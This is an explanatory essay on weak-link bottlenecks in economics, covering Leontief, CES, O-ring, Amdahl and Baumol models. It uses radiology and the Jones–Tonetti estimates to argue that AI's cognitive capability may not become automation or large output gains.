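# Weakest-Link Bottlenecks: Why Cognitive AI Capability May Not Become Automation

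## Capability, automation and diffusion

A weak link is an essential task whose low output or poor quality holds back everything that depends on it. Economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) use the idea to explain why AI systems may change less than their capabilities suggest. If a job includes tasks that machines cannot take over, a very capable machine may finish its part in seconds and barely change the job's total output. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how tight such limits are and how long they will last. Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish between a machine becoming able to do some work, a firm buying the machine, and the machine doing the work unsupervised.

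Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, are the usual example. Their images are digital, much of their work is pattern recognition, and researchers can score a reading against a confirmed diagnosis. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, said people should stop training radiologists. CheXNet, a 2017 AI model, detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists and takes less than a second per scan. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models (Deena Mousa, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Works in Progress, 2025). *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that generate preliminary interpretations or suggest diagnoses. Yet American demand for radiologists has climbed to a record.

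Part of the explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans. A study that followed staff radiologists in three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest overseeing scans, discussing results with the treating doctors and occasionally with patients, teaching trainees and reviewing orders. One of Mousa's readers fairly noted in a comment that the other 64 percent includes meals, as well as teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists never do, so someone who mainly reads scans probably spends more than half the working day on them. AI also could not do all of the reading when Mousa wrote. Most tools looked for a single finding in one type of image, and accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital. The delay in radiology is therefore due partly to the limits of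 the AI and only partly to the rest of the job.

### From exposure to diffusion

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, such as reading a chest X-ray or telephoning a surgeon about it. A job is a bundle of tasks. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) gives a short history of this approach. Autor, Levy and Murnane classified tasks as routine or non-routine and as cognitive or manual, and argued that automation replaces people in routine tasks and complements them in the others. Acemoglu and Restrepo then modelled output as produced by a continuous range of tasks divided between labour and capital, so that workers' share of income depends on whether new tasks for people appear faster than machines take over old ones.

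An AI judgment is a decision, diagnosis, plan or assessment made by an AI system, such as a report of a probable tumour on an X-ray. Judgments like this belong to the AI part of radiology, which is the cognitive portion of the job that AI could perform.

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up. The most cited estimates come from a 2023 paper, *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI. Using the US government's catalogue of what each occupation does, they counted a task as exposed if a tool built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. By that rule, 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent had at least half. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out that these figures describe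 what was technically feasible for an early-2023 model on a list of separate tasks, but policy analysts still use them to decide which workers need protection. The measure is also unstable. When Yin and colleagues applied the same rule with three newer models as judges, they found a 3.6-fold divergence in average exposure.

Automation means a machine does a task from start to finish without a person doing or checking it, while augmentation means a person does the task with a machine's help and is responsible for the result. American regulators draw nearly the same line. A licensed physician using an assistive tool must read the scan and sign the chart. An autonomous tool needs no physician, but its maker must meet a much higher standard. IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, is one of the few autonomous products. Clinics may use it only on adults not already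 diagnosed with the disease, and if glare or poor focus spoils the image, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye care professional.

Most of the rest is augmentation, which does not always save time. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check every flag for false alarms.

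Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the technology's spread through firms and households until it is in ordinary use. A 2024 investigation estimated that 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19 percent of respondents who had started piloting or deploying AI reported a high degree of success.

A technology can also spread before it is useful. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying for computer-aided reading of mammograms (X-rays of the breast) in 2001, and by 2010 clinicians were using such software on about 74 percent of US mammograms. A study of 430,000 screening mammograms taken at 43 community clinics between 1998 and 2002 found that clinics that adopted the software performed 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018.

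### The inference in three premises

Anyone who predicts mass job losses, or a leap in output, from the abilities of AI alone is relying on an argument like this one, usually without spelling it out:

1. AI can do the cognitive tasks in a job.
2. Firms will therefore hand those tasks to AI.
3. The rest of the job will then shrink or follow, so that output and employment change in proportion.

In radiology that gives Hinton's forecast. AI reads the scans, hospitals let it, and the radiologist goes the way of the reading.

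Physical work limits how far the first premise applies. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) uses truck drivers as an example, quoting Karen Levy's account of the trade. Besides driving, truckers secure loads, inspect the vehicle twice a day, make repairs, keep refrigerated food at the right temperature, sometimes load and unload, and deal with customers and paperwork. Levy expects machines to take over some of this other work eventually, but much later than highway driving. An AI that drove perfectly on the highway would therefore satisfy the first premise for only one of a trucker's tasks.

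Integration and liability are reasons to doubt the second premise. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes that exposure scores leave open whether firms will adopt AI, which tasks they will give it and whether anyone will lose a job as a result. A hospital that wants AI to read its scans has to run dozens of models, each answering one question, and check that they still work on its own scanners and patients. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. The hospital also needs insurance, and standard malpractice contracts now often cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed. Better AI would make integration much easier but would do less to resolve liability, because a patient harmed by a very accurate machine would still need someone to hold responsible in court.

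The third premise fails if the tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the others. Suppose reading takes 36 of every 100 hours of radiologists' work and AI does all of it instantly. The other 64 hours remain, so the same staff can handle at most 100/64, or about 1.56, times as many patients, however good the AI becomes. For a radiologist who spends 70 percent of the day reading, the ceiling is about 3.3 times. Both calculations assume that nobody can skip or shorten the remaining work. How far that assumption holds depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) argues that exposure scores may have a similar problem, because averaging the scores of an occupation's tasks may wrongly imply that the tasks add up. Two occupations with the same average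 can fare very differently if the exposed tasks are steps in a chain or depend on one another for quality.

Speeding up a task may not reduce employment, because it can increase demand and create more work for the people who do the tasks around it. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' productivity rose 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. Mousa writes that hospitals laid off no radiologists after such changes because doctors ordered more scans once results came back sooner. Imaging per insured American patient grew by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

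The inference from cognitive capability to automation can still hold for some work. Machines already make 94 percent of content moderation decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram. Taking down a post requires no physical step or licensed signature, and a single mistake usually does little harm, so all three premises come close to holding. How many jobs resemble moderation rather than radiology is an empirical question, and the answer may change as AI improves.

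### Economists, AI researchers and "normal technology"

Many economists accept that AI is improving very fast but still expect the gains to come slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the growth economist Charles Jones observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which calculation to run. He thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will raise growth above the 2 percent a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years. But he argues that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Timothy Taylor, who edits the journal that published a version of Jones's essay, draws a firmer forecast from it on his blog, the Conversable Economist (2026). He expects AI to have modest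 effects on total growth for a decade or two.

The opposing view is that superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, will remove the downstream bottlenecks and compress a century of progress into a few years. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which disputes this view, attributes it to many AI chief executives. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, makes its own case in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Its members expect AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and to become so capable that today's lists of what AI cannot do no longer matter. They expect more barriers in industry than in offices, especially where industry needs robots and refitted factories, but do not think those barriers are insurmountable.

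Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is the best-known statement of the view that AI will change the economy slowly. They separate four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, often with changes to firms, laws and habits. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives one example per stage: language models, AI code editors, individuals making simple apps with those editors, and extremely personalised software. Each stage has its own speed limit. New methods can arrive overnight, but factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect AI's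 economic effects to take decades, even if the methods improve arbitrarily fast, because most of the limits lie outside the AI system and a better design cannot remove them. They say the essay is part prediction and part advice. Their argument that societies should not quickly hand high-stakes decisions to AI is a reason to want slow diffusion, which is weaker evidence that diffusion will be slow.

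The AI Futures Project responds that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious adopters, although the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital might spend months approving a tool that predicts sepsis, but its doctors can open a chatbot on their own. In one study, 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A general system that takes instructions in plain language fits into work about as easily as a new assistant, so it spreads without the institution's approval.

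In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that diffusion depends on how many people use a capability, for how long and for what, not just on whether it has been deployed. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. The two figures come from different surveys with different questions, and both are old for this field, so they don't establish how quickly doctors are adopting AI.

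Even the higher figure, though, measures augmentation. A doctor who types in a treatment plan and asks what is missing still makes the decision and is responsible for it, so fast adoption of this kind does not prove the second premise. Steve Newman, reviewing the essay in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* (2025), raises a possibility that would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case more. Firms had to rebuild their factories around the electric motor, but a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt to the existing job, learning the hospital's records system and unwritten routines much as a new employee does. The decades of reorganisation that electricity required would then be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

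## How weak links limit production

The ceiling of 1.56 for radiologists depends on the assumption that every patient needs fixed amounts of both reading and other work. Economists express assumptions like this in a production function, a formula that gives output from the amount of each input. Four formulas are common in arguments about AI, and people often treat them as a single idea. Leontief and CES functions describe how much of each task gets done, Kremer's O-ring function describes how well workers do it, and Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes how long it takes.

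### From the scarcest task to a flexible average

The strictest formula takes its name from the economist Wassily Leontief. Output equals the scarcest task:

Y = min(x₁, x₂)

A workshop with ten bicycle frames and a hundred pairs of wheels can sell only ten bicycles, and more wheels won't help. Likewise, if production needs two tasks in fixed proportions and starts with the right amount of each, using AI to do ten times as much of the first won't raise output while the second stays the same.

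Little real work is quite so rigid. A radiologist with no time to telephone a surgeon can send a written report, which is worse than a conversation but better than nothing. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows for this through one number, σ, the elasticity of substitution. For two equally weighted tasks:

Y = (½·x₁^ρ + ½·x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Charles Jones (2010) points out in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* that this function is a generalised average. It equals the minimum at σ = 0 (the Leontief case), the harmonic mean at σ = 0.5, the geometric mean at σ = 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), and the arithmetic mean when inputs are perfect substitutes. The lower σ is, the closer the average is to the smallest input.

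Suppose σ = 0.5, so that ρ = −1. Both tasks start at 1, and so does output. If the first task rises to 10, the reciprocals of the two amounts are 0.1 and 1, which average 0.55. Output is the reciprocal of that average, 1.82. The same increase with other values of σ gives the following multiples of the original output.

| σ | One task raised 10 times | 100 times | Without limit | 10 times, with workers reassigned |
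|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Leontief) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 | 2.96 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.16 | 10.0 | no ceiling | 3.16 |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.50 | 50.5 | no ceiling | 10.0 |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling no matter how much the first task improves. For two equally weighted tasks, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the original output. At σ = 0.5, output can at most double, and a tenfold improvement in the first task achieves most of that gain. At σ = 0.9, the tasks are still complements, but the ceiling is 512 times the original output, which would hardly be a limit in practice. The argument for slow change therefore depends on σ being well below 1, not just on tasks being complements, and economists' estimates of σ vary.

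The ceiling also depends on the improved task's weight. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling rises from 2 to 5 if that weight is 80 percent instead of 50.

### Moving workers to the slow task

The first three columns of results hold the second task fixed. In practice, workers freed from the fast task can help with the slow one. Suppose a firm needs two tasks in equal amounts and has one worker on each. If the first task becomes ten times as productive, the firm can put 0.18 of a worker on it and 1.82 on the other, and get 1.82 units of each. Output rises by 82 percent even though the tasks are perfect complements. The last column of the table shows the effect of the same reallocation for other values of σ. With perfect substitutes, everyone moves to the faster task and output rises tenfold.

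Jones shows that if a market can move labour and capital freely, output in the Leontief case depends on the harmonic mean of the inputs' productivities instead of the minimum. At the other extreme, where inputs are perfect substitutes, it depends on the maximum instead of the arithmetic mean. He wanted to explain why average income in the richest countries is more than 50 times that in the poorest. In his example, instructions for making socks are of little use to a factory that cannot import knitting machines, find spare parts, count on the electricity supply or obtain the right permits. Fixing one or two of these problems may do very little while the others remain.

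Jones found that complementarity between inputs had a smaller effect than the weak-link story suggests. He compared a rich country, modelled on the United States, with a poor one, modelled on China and India, and calculated how much the gap between them widened once firms had to buy inputs from each other. In his baseline case, the gap grew 5.5-fold if the inputs combined in Cobb-Douglas fashion and 6.8-fold if they were nearly perfect complements. In some of his other scenarios, stronger complementarity made the gap smaller. Most of the widening came from inefficiency compounding when each firm's output is another firm's input. Complementarity added less because the economy could send extra labour and capital to its weakest sectors.

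This is some reassurance about the harm a lagging sector can do, but it does not apply neatly to AI. Jones modelled many sectors whose productivity varied widely, and none of them improved without limit. When a single input does improve without limit, output has a ceiling if σ = 0.5 but not if σ = 1.

Amdahl's law gives the same limit in terms of time. If a fraction p of a job's original time goes on work that a machine can speed up s times, the whole job gets faster by

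speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.36 and s infinitely large, Amdahl's law gives the radiologists' 1.56. With half the time on each task and a tenfold improvement in one, it again gives 1.82. The results match because Amdahl's law is the Leontief case with workers free to move between tasks. The job needs both parts in fixed proportions, and time saved on one goes into the other.

The formula is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, but his original paper contains no equations. Amdahl (1967) argued against the idea that engineers could keep making computers faster by wiring many processors together. About 40 percent of the instructions a computer executed were housekeeping, such as moving data around, and these apparently had to run one after another. A specialised machine might halve that share, or conceivably cut it a little more. He calculated that even then, extra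 processors could raise throughput at most five to seven times. Effort on parallel processing was wasted unless engineers sped up sequential processing by nearly as much.

Twenty years later Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results that seemed to break the rule. On a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories, the sequential part of three engineering problems took 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the time, so the formula predicts a speed-up of about 110 to 200. Gustafson's team measured 1,016 to 1,021. The formula was correct, but it assumes people do the same amount of work on a faster machine. Engineers instead ran bigger and more detailed simulations in the same time, and the sequential part barely grew.

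In some jobs, AI can avoid the bottleneck in the same way, depending on whether the slow part of the work grows with the fast part. If faster reading leads doctors to order more scans, the slow work grows too, because someone must oversee each new scan and discuss the result. If the hospital instead uses the extra capacity to examine each existing scan far more thoroughly, the slow work may stay about the same. Patients would then get better diagnoses, but the hospital would not see many more patients.

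### When small flaws multiply

Speed and quantity leave out mistakes. The space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components, exploded in 1986 because cold weather at launch caused its O-rings, a set of rubber seals, to malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a production function around failures of this sort. He defines a worker's quality at a task, q, as the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, once the worker has done it. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one who always knocks 5 percent off its value. Leaving aside capital and the size of the firm, output as a share of its maximum is

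Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If output is the product of the quality of each task, ten tasks done at quality 0.9 give an output of about 0.35, so a firm whose workers are all fairly good loses about two-thirds of the potential value. If AI does nine of the tasks perfectly and the tenth stays at 0.9, output is 0.9. If the tenth is at 0.5, output is 0.5, and the other nine can't raise it because they are already perfect.

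Kremer is often cited for the idea of a weakest link, but his production function differs from Leontief's, in which output equals the lowest task quality. Suppose ten tasks are each done at quality 0.9. Perfecting nine of them would leave output at 0.9 under Leontief's function but raise it about 2.6 times under Kremer's, where a given percentage improvement in any task raises output by the same percentage, whatever the task's current quality. Gains are still limited because quality cannot exceed 1. An AI that takes over one task from a person working at 0.9 can raise output by at most 11 percent, however much better it is than the best human.

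In Kremer's model, halving quality in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, cuts output by 75 percent, compared with 50 percent under a Leontief function. Workers in the other tasks then gain less by improving, so they have less reason to train. Kremer thought that small differences in skill between countries could grow into very large differences in income this way.

Kremer's most important assumption is that quantity cannot make up for poor quality. In an example adapted from Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a band whose drummer sometimes misses the beat gains nothing by adding a second drummer. For AI, this means that a system that can produce a thousand passable answers is no substitute for one that produces a correct answer.

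The assumption fails for work with backups. Kremer gives the example of a second pilot who can take over if the first fails. If each pilot succeeds 90 percent of the time and their failures are independent, together they succeed 99 percent of the time. If each of the ten tasks had such a backup, output would rise from 0.35 to 0.90 without anyone becoming more skilled. Cheap AI makes backups cheap, which is a good reason to doubt that unreliability will hold AI back for long. But someone has to notice the first failure, and the two failures have to be independent. They may not be if the backup is a copy of the same model, since both copies may well make the same mistake.

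The order of tasks also matters. Where workers can spot a defective item and stop working on it, a mistake wastes the most work at the end, when the item already contains everyone else's effort. Kremer illustrates this with Rembrandt's studio, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before Rembrandt painted the face and hands. A firm that uses AI for first drafts and its best people for the final version follows the same logic.

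Better quality can also change what firms make. In Kremer's model, firms choose how many tasks their product involves, and those with more reliable workers choose more complicated products. A process with ten steps at quality 0.9 retains 35 percent of its value, while a process at quality 0.99 can have about 105 steps and retain the same share. The 11 percent limit therefore applies only to a firm that keeps making the same thing in the same way.

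Some firms avoid a weak link by producing the input themselves. Kremer describes how McDonald's in Russia could not buy good enough beef locally and was not allowed to import it, so it arranged its own production. This gave the company a longer chain to manage, with more places for something to go wrong. Trade is often a simpler solution, so Kremer thought import restrictions could do far more damage than standard estimates implied.

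### Baumol's cost disease

When a machine makes a task ten times as productive, the task becomes cheaper. If the tasks are complements, firms don't buy enough extra of it to offset the lower price, so they spend less on it. Suppose two tasks each account for half of a firm's costs, and the price of one falls by 90 percent. With σ = 0.5, its share of total cost drops from 50 percent to 24 percent. In the Leontief case it drops to 9 percent. At σ = 1 it stays at 50 percent, and at σ = 2, where the tasks are substitutes, it rises to 91 percent as the firm uses the cheap task in place of the other.

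As a task's share of costs falls, further improvements to it become less valuable. With σ = 0.5, the first 90 percent cut in the task's price lowers the firm's cost per unit of output by 57 percent. A second 90 percent cut lowers the remaining cost by 30 percent, and a third by 12 percent. By then the firm spends almost all its money on the task that has not improved.

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) describes the same pattern across a whole economy, now known as Baumol's cost disease. Industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly take up more of it. Schools and hospitals become relatively expensive even if teachers and nurses are as productive as before, because their employers have to keep pay in line with other industries without a matching gain in productivity to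 cover it.

*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay in the AI magazine The Gradient, illustrates this with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. AI makes writing a hundred times as fast but does nothing for construction. Because people still want buildings and think-pieces are a poor substitute, the economy might only double in size, almost exactly the result for σ = 0.5 in the table. The essay also cites work by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found in historical American data that uneven innovation across industries had slowed overall productivity growth. Some of the lag in services' productivity growth may be a measurement problem, since *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* (2023) notes that productivity in services is hard to measure.

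An input with a small cost share can still matter for growth while it improves very quickly, as computers did in the late 1990s. Computer prices fell by nearly 28 percent a year between 1995 and 1998, according to Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000). Firms responded by buying far more computers, and computer hardware's contribution to American growth rose more than fivefold, to 0.46 percentage points a year. That is a large contribution from a single product in an economy where output per person usually grows by 2 percent a year.

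In his 2026 slides on AI, Jones shows that information technology has earned only about 3 to 4.5 percent of American value added since the mid-1980s, although computers are now everywhere. He takes this as evidence of weak links, with falling prices cancelling out rising use. But if the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 0.5 and nothing else had changed, such steep price falls should have shrunk the share to almost nothing over four decades. Either σ is closer to 1 or firms kept finding new tasks for computers, and we can't tell which from the flat share.

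### Automating one task after another

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), put new tasks and falling prices into one model. The economy needs many complementary tasks. People do each task until someone finds a way to automate it, and then capital (machines and software) does it. Automating more tasks raises the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, but adding machines to tasks that are already automated lowers it, because the output of those tasks gets cheaper.

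Labour can keep most of the income while doing few of the tasks. Suppose machines do 90 of 100 tasks, σ is 0.5, and each automated task yields 18 times as much output as each human one. At σ = 0.5, total spending on a task is inversely proportional to its output, so buyers spend 18 times as much on each human task as on each automated one. If each automated task brings in one unit of income, the 90 automated tasks bring in 90 units and the ten human tasks bring in 180, so workers earn two-thirds of the total.

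The economists get a similar result from a simulation in which a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year. Machines end up doing nearly everything, yet workers still earn about two-thirds of income. Growth settles at a steady rate and continues because the same workforce concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks and gets more of each one done. But if automation is fast enough relative to investment, capital's share of income can approach 100 percent. The economists say they don't know enough about the pace of automation to tell which case is realistic.

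Once machines do every task, no human weak link remains, and in the model growth itself speeds up as technology improves. Aghion and colleagues describe how energy could still hold back such an economy if it is essential and hard to improve. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient, partly because physics limits how much work an engine can get out of heat.

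They also set out the best argument against their own caution. A superintelligence that did only cognitive tasks might have a modest direct effect on output, because physical tasks are essential. But it could also research better ways to do those physical tasks. If that research succeeds quickly enough, the weak link improves along with everything else and output can grow explosively. The disagreement is then about how far additional cognitive work can raise physical productivity, which σ does not measure.

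### When the best item counts

Some production depends mostly on its best parts rather than its worst. A subscriber to a film library with ten good films and a thousand bad ones watches the good ones, so removing the bad ones would make little difference. An investor who puts equal stakes in ten start-ups triples the money if nine return nothing and one returns 30 times its stake. If one of the nine had returned its stake, the total would have been 31 stakes instead of 30.

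The CES formula also covers this case. As ρ goes to infinity, the average becomes the maximum, which economists associate with superstars. Quantity can then replace quality. If each of ten independent attempts has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. The remaining 35 percent is the chance that all ten fail, which is the same as the chance in the O-ring calculation that ten steps all go right at 90 percent each. With 100 attempts, success is nearly certain. AI that produces thousands of ideas at low cost, most of them poor, could be very valuable for work like this, provided that someone can also pick out the good ones at low cost.

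Wei (2016) notes that film companies typically approve a project more than a year before its release, when they do not know how good it will be. They keep several films in production and look for clues in how similar films have sold. The best film may be enough to give the company a good year, but nobody can tell in advance which one it will be, so the company has to pay for the others too.

Trade data suggest that such cases are common. *Superstar Products by Superstar Exporters* finds that a firm's few most successful products make it a top exporter, more than its range or its average product. Those superstar products account for more than half of exports in their sectors. In the model in *Diversity and Trade* (Maggi and Grossman 2000), a country whose workers have similar talent exports goods that need many tasks done well together, while a country with a wider spread of talent exports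 goods that depend more on individual success.

A single industry often contains both patterns. In Jones's model of rich and poor countries, the inputs to production are complements, with σ = 0.5, and the finished goods are substitutes, with σ = 3. A bank can't do without computers, but someone looking for entertainment can play a computer game, watch television or go for a bike ride. Viewers can likewise choose freely among films, but each film needs a script, actors, sound and a distributor, and a terrible soundtrack can ruin a film with a fine script. AI that wrote excellent scripts for free would let a studio choose the best of thousands, but the studio would still need a cast and crew for every film it released.

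## What unlimited cognitive AI would add to output

If a film studio got its scripts for free, its other costs would stay the same. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) works out the same limit for a whole economy by supposing that machines become infinitely productive at one group of tasks, such as writing software, while every other task stays as it is today. Because no machine will be infinitely productive, the result is an upper limit on the gain in output. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, and on s, the share of total costs that firms spent on the improved tasks beforehand.

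The derivation starts from the CES function, with every task sorted into one of two groups. Call the output of the tasks that AI takes over A, and the output of all the others B:

Y^ρ = a·A^ρ + b·B^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Nobody can observe the weights a and b directly. But if firms compete and minimize their costs, each term's share of the total on the right equals that group's share of spending, which is s for the first term and 1 − s for the second.

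Now let A grow without limit. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so A^ρ shrinks towards zero and the first term disappears. Y^ρ falls to 1 − s of its old value. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ, which is also negative, turns that fall into a rise in output:

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and for a small group of tasks the percentage gain is roughly equal to their cost share. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. The gain is 0.7 percent at σ = 0.25 and 6 percent at σ = 0.75. The 2 percent figure is roughly the size of the software publishing industry and excludes programmers who work for banks or carmakers, so the true cost share of programming is higher.

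Labour receives two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for tasks a remote worker could do on a computer. This makes s, cognitive labour's share of GDP, one-third. Unlimited cognitive AI would then raise output by 50 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 238 percent at σ = 0.75, but by only 19 percent (they give 18) at their preferred value, σ = 0.3. The result depends much less on s than on σ. If s were 40 percent, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 24 percent.

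These are one-time gains. If AI took over all cognitive tasks within ten years, a 50 percent rise in output would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth, and a 19 percent rise would add about 1.75. Even the smaller gain would nearly double America's usual 2 percent growth for that decade. Growth would then return to its earlier rate unless AI had also sped up research, an effect this calculation leaves out.

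### Where the freed workers go

Amdahl's law gives a larger gain than the 19 percent from Jones and Tonetti's formula because it assumes that the time a machine saves goes into the rest of the job. If a machine saves a third of the time, output rises by 50 percent. Jones and Tonetti's formula holds the amount of every other task fixed, so the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces add nothing to output afterwards.

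In a simple example, two tasks have equal weight, σ is 0.5, one worker does each task, and output starts at 1. If a machine does an unlimited amount of the first task, output rises to 2, which matches the formula for s = 1/2. If the first worker, now idle, moves to the second task and is just as good at it as the second worker, twice as much of that task gets done and output rises to 4.

In an economy where labour is the only input and every worker can do every task, moving the freed workers to the remaining tasks always multiplies output by another 1/(1 − s). This changes the exponent in the formula from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). Jones and Tonetti include this effect in their wider model, where labour becomes more productive as it concentrates on fewer tasks, but they leave it out of the calculation for cognitive AI.

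A real economy also needs buildings and equipment. Suppose cognitive labour, other labour and capital each account for a third of costs, and σ is the same between each pair. The table shows how much output rises when AI does all the cognitive work, first with everything else fixed, then with the freed workers moving into other labour and doubling its supply, and finally with capital also growing in proportion to output.

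| σ | Nothing else changes | Freed workers do other tasks | Capital grows too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 30% | 138% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 48% | 169% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 300% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 368% | 1,500% |

At σ = 0.3, the gain grows from 19 to 169 percent once workers and capital adjust. The headline figure is therefore best read as a short-run estimate, for an economy in which AI has replaced the office workers but they have not yet moved to other work.

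The gains in the last column depend on the optimistic assumption that freed workers are immediately as productive in other tasks as the people already doing them. An accountant would need time to learn to rewire a building, and might never do it as well as an electrician. If freed workers were half as productive as those people, the gain at σ = 0.3 with fixed capital would be 39 percent instead of 48.

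Total wages could also fall. At σ = 0.3, if twice as many people shared the same vans, tools and buildings, labour's share of income would fall from two-thirds to about 17 percent. Output would rise by almost half, but total wages would drop by more than 60 percent. They would recover only as firms built more equipment, which takes years. At σ = 0.5, total wages would stay the same in the short run.

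Some evidence suggests that people shift their effort when machines take over part of their work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured the exposure of workers' tasks to AI and machine learning between 2010 and 2023. Demand for labour fell in the more exposed tasks. But when the exposure was concentrated in a few of an occupation's tasks, workers could move their effort to the others, which offset some of the loss. This is the freed-worker example within a single job, and it provides little evidence about harder moves, such as from a closed accounting department into nursing or construction.

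The formula also assumes that AI doesn't help people with the tasks they keep, because in Jones and Tonetti's model either a machine or a person does each task. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a blog post about an earlier version of their paper, points out that people and AI often do a task together. An electrician who photographs a fuse box and gets a correct diagnosis in seconds will finish more jobs in a day. If AI made both people and capital 20 percent more productive at the remaining tasks, output would rise by a further 20 percent whatever the value of σ, and the 19 percent gain would become 43 percent.

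The post also points out that firms have strong reasons to aim their research at their bottlenecks, while in the model new ideas improve all tasks. Its author admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) goes further and questions whether people will keep the physical tasks. On this view, σ stops mattering for the argument once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour, because robots, unlike workers, can be multiplied. The static calculation cannot address this, because it assumes that AI automates a third of the economy and then stops.

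### How low is σ?

Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 in slides from January 2026 and 0.3 in the March version of their paper. Bayesian Investor, writing in July, gives their value as 0.2. With everything else held fixed, those three values imply that unlimited cognitive AI would raise output by 50, 19 and 11 percent.

Jones and Tonetti's main evidence is research on a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Economists have estimated it many times because national accounts and company records show how much firms spend on each. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues, who argue for a mean of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and Young (2025) about 0.4 to 0.5.

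The two elasticities differ because a firm can respond to higher wages in two ways. It can rely more on the tasks that machines already do, which is hard when the tasks are complements. It can also buy machines for tasks that people used to do. Studies of capital and labour reflect both responses, while σ reflects only the first, so Jones and Tonetti conclude that σ must be lower than the measured figure.

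The logic is sound, but an upper bound of 0.7 doesn't establish that σ is 0.3, because it is compatible with almost any lower value. Taken at face value, a σ of 0.3 implies a 19 percent gain from cognitive AI, while 0.7 implies 158 percent. If one σ applies to the whole economy, the three studies do rule out the enormous gains that come with σ near 1.

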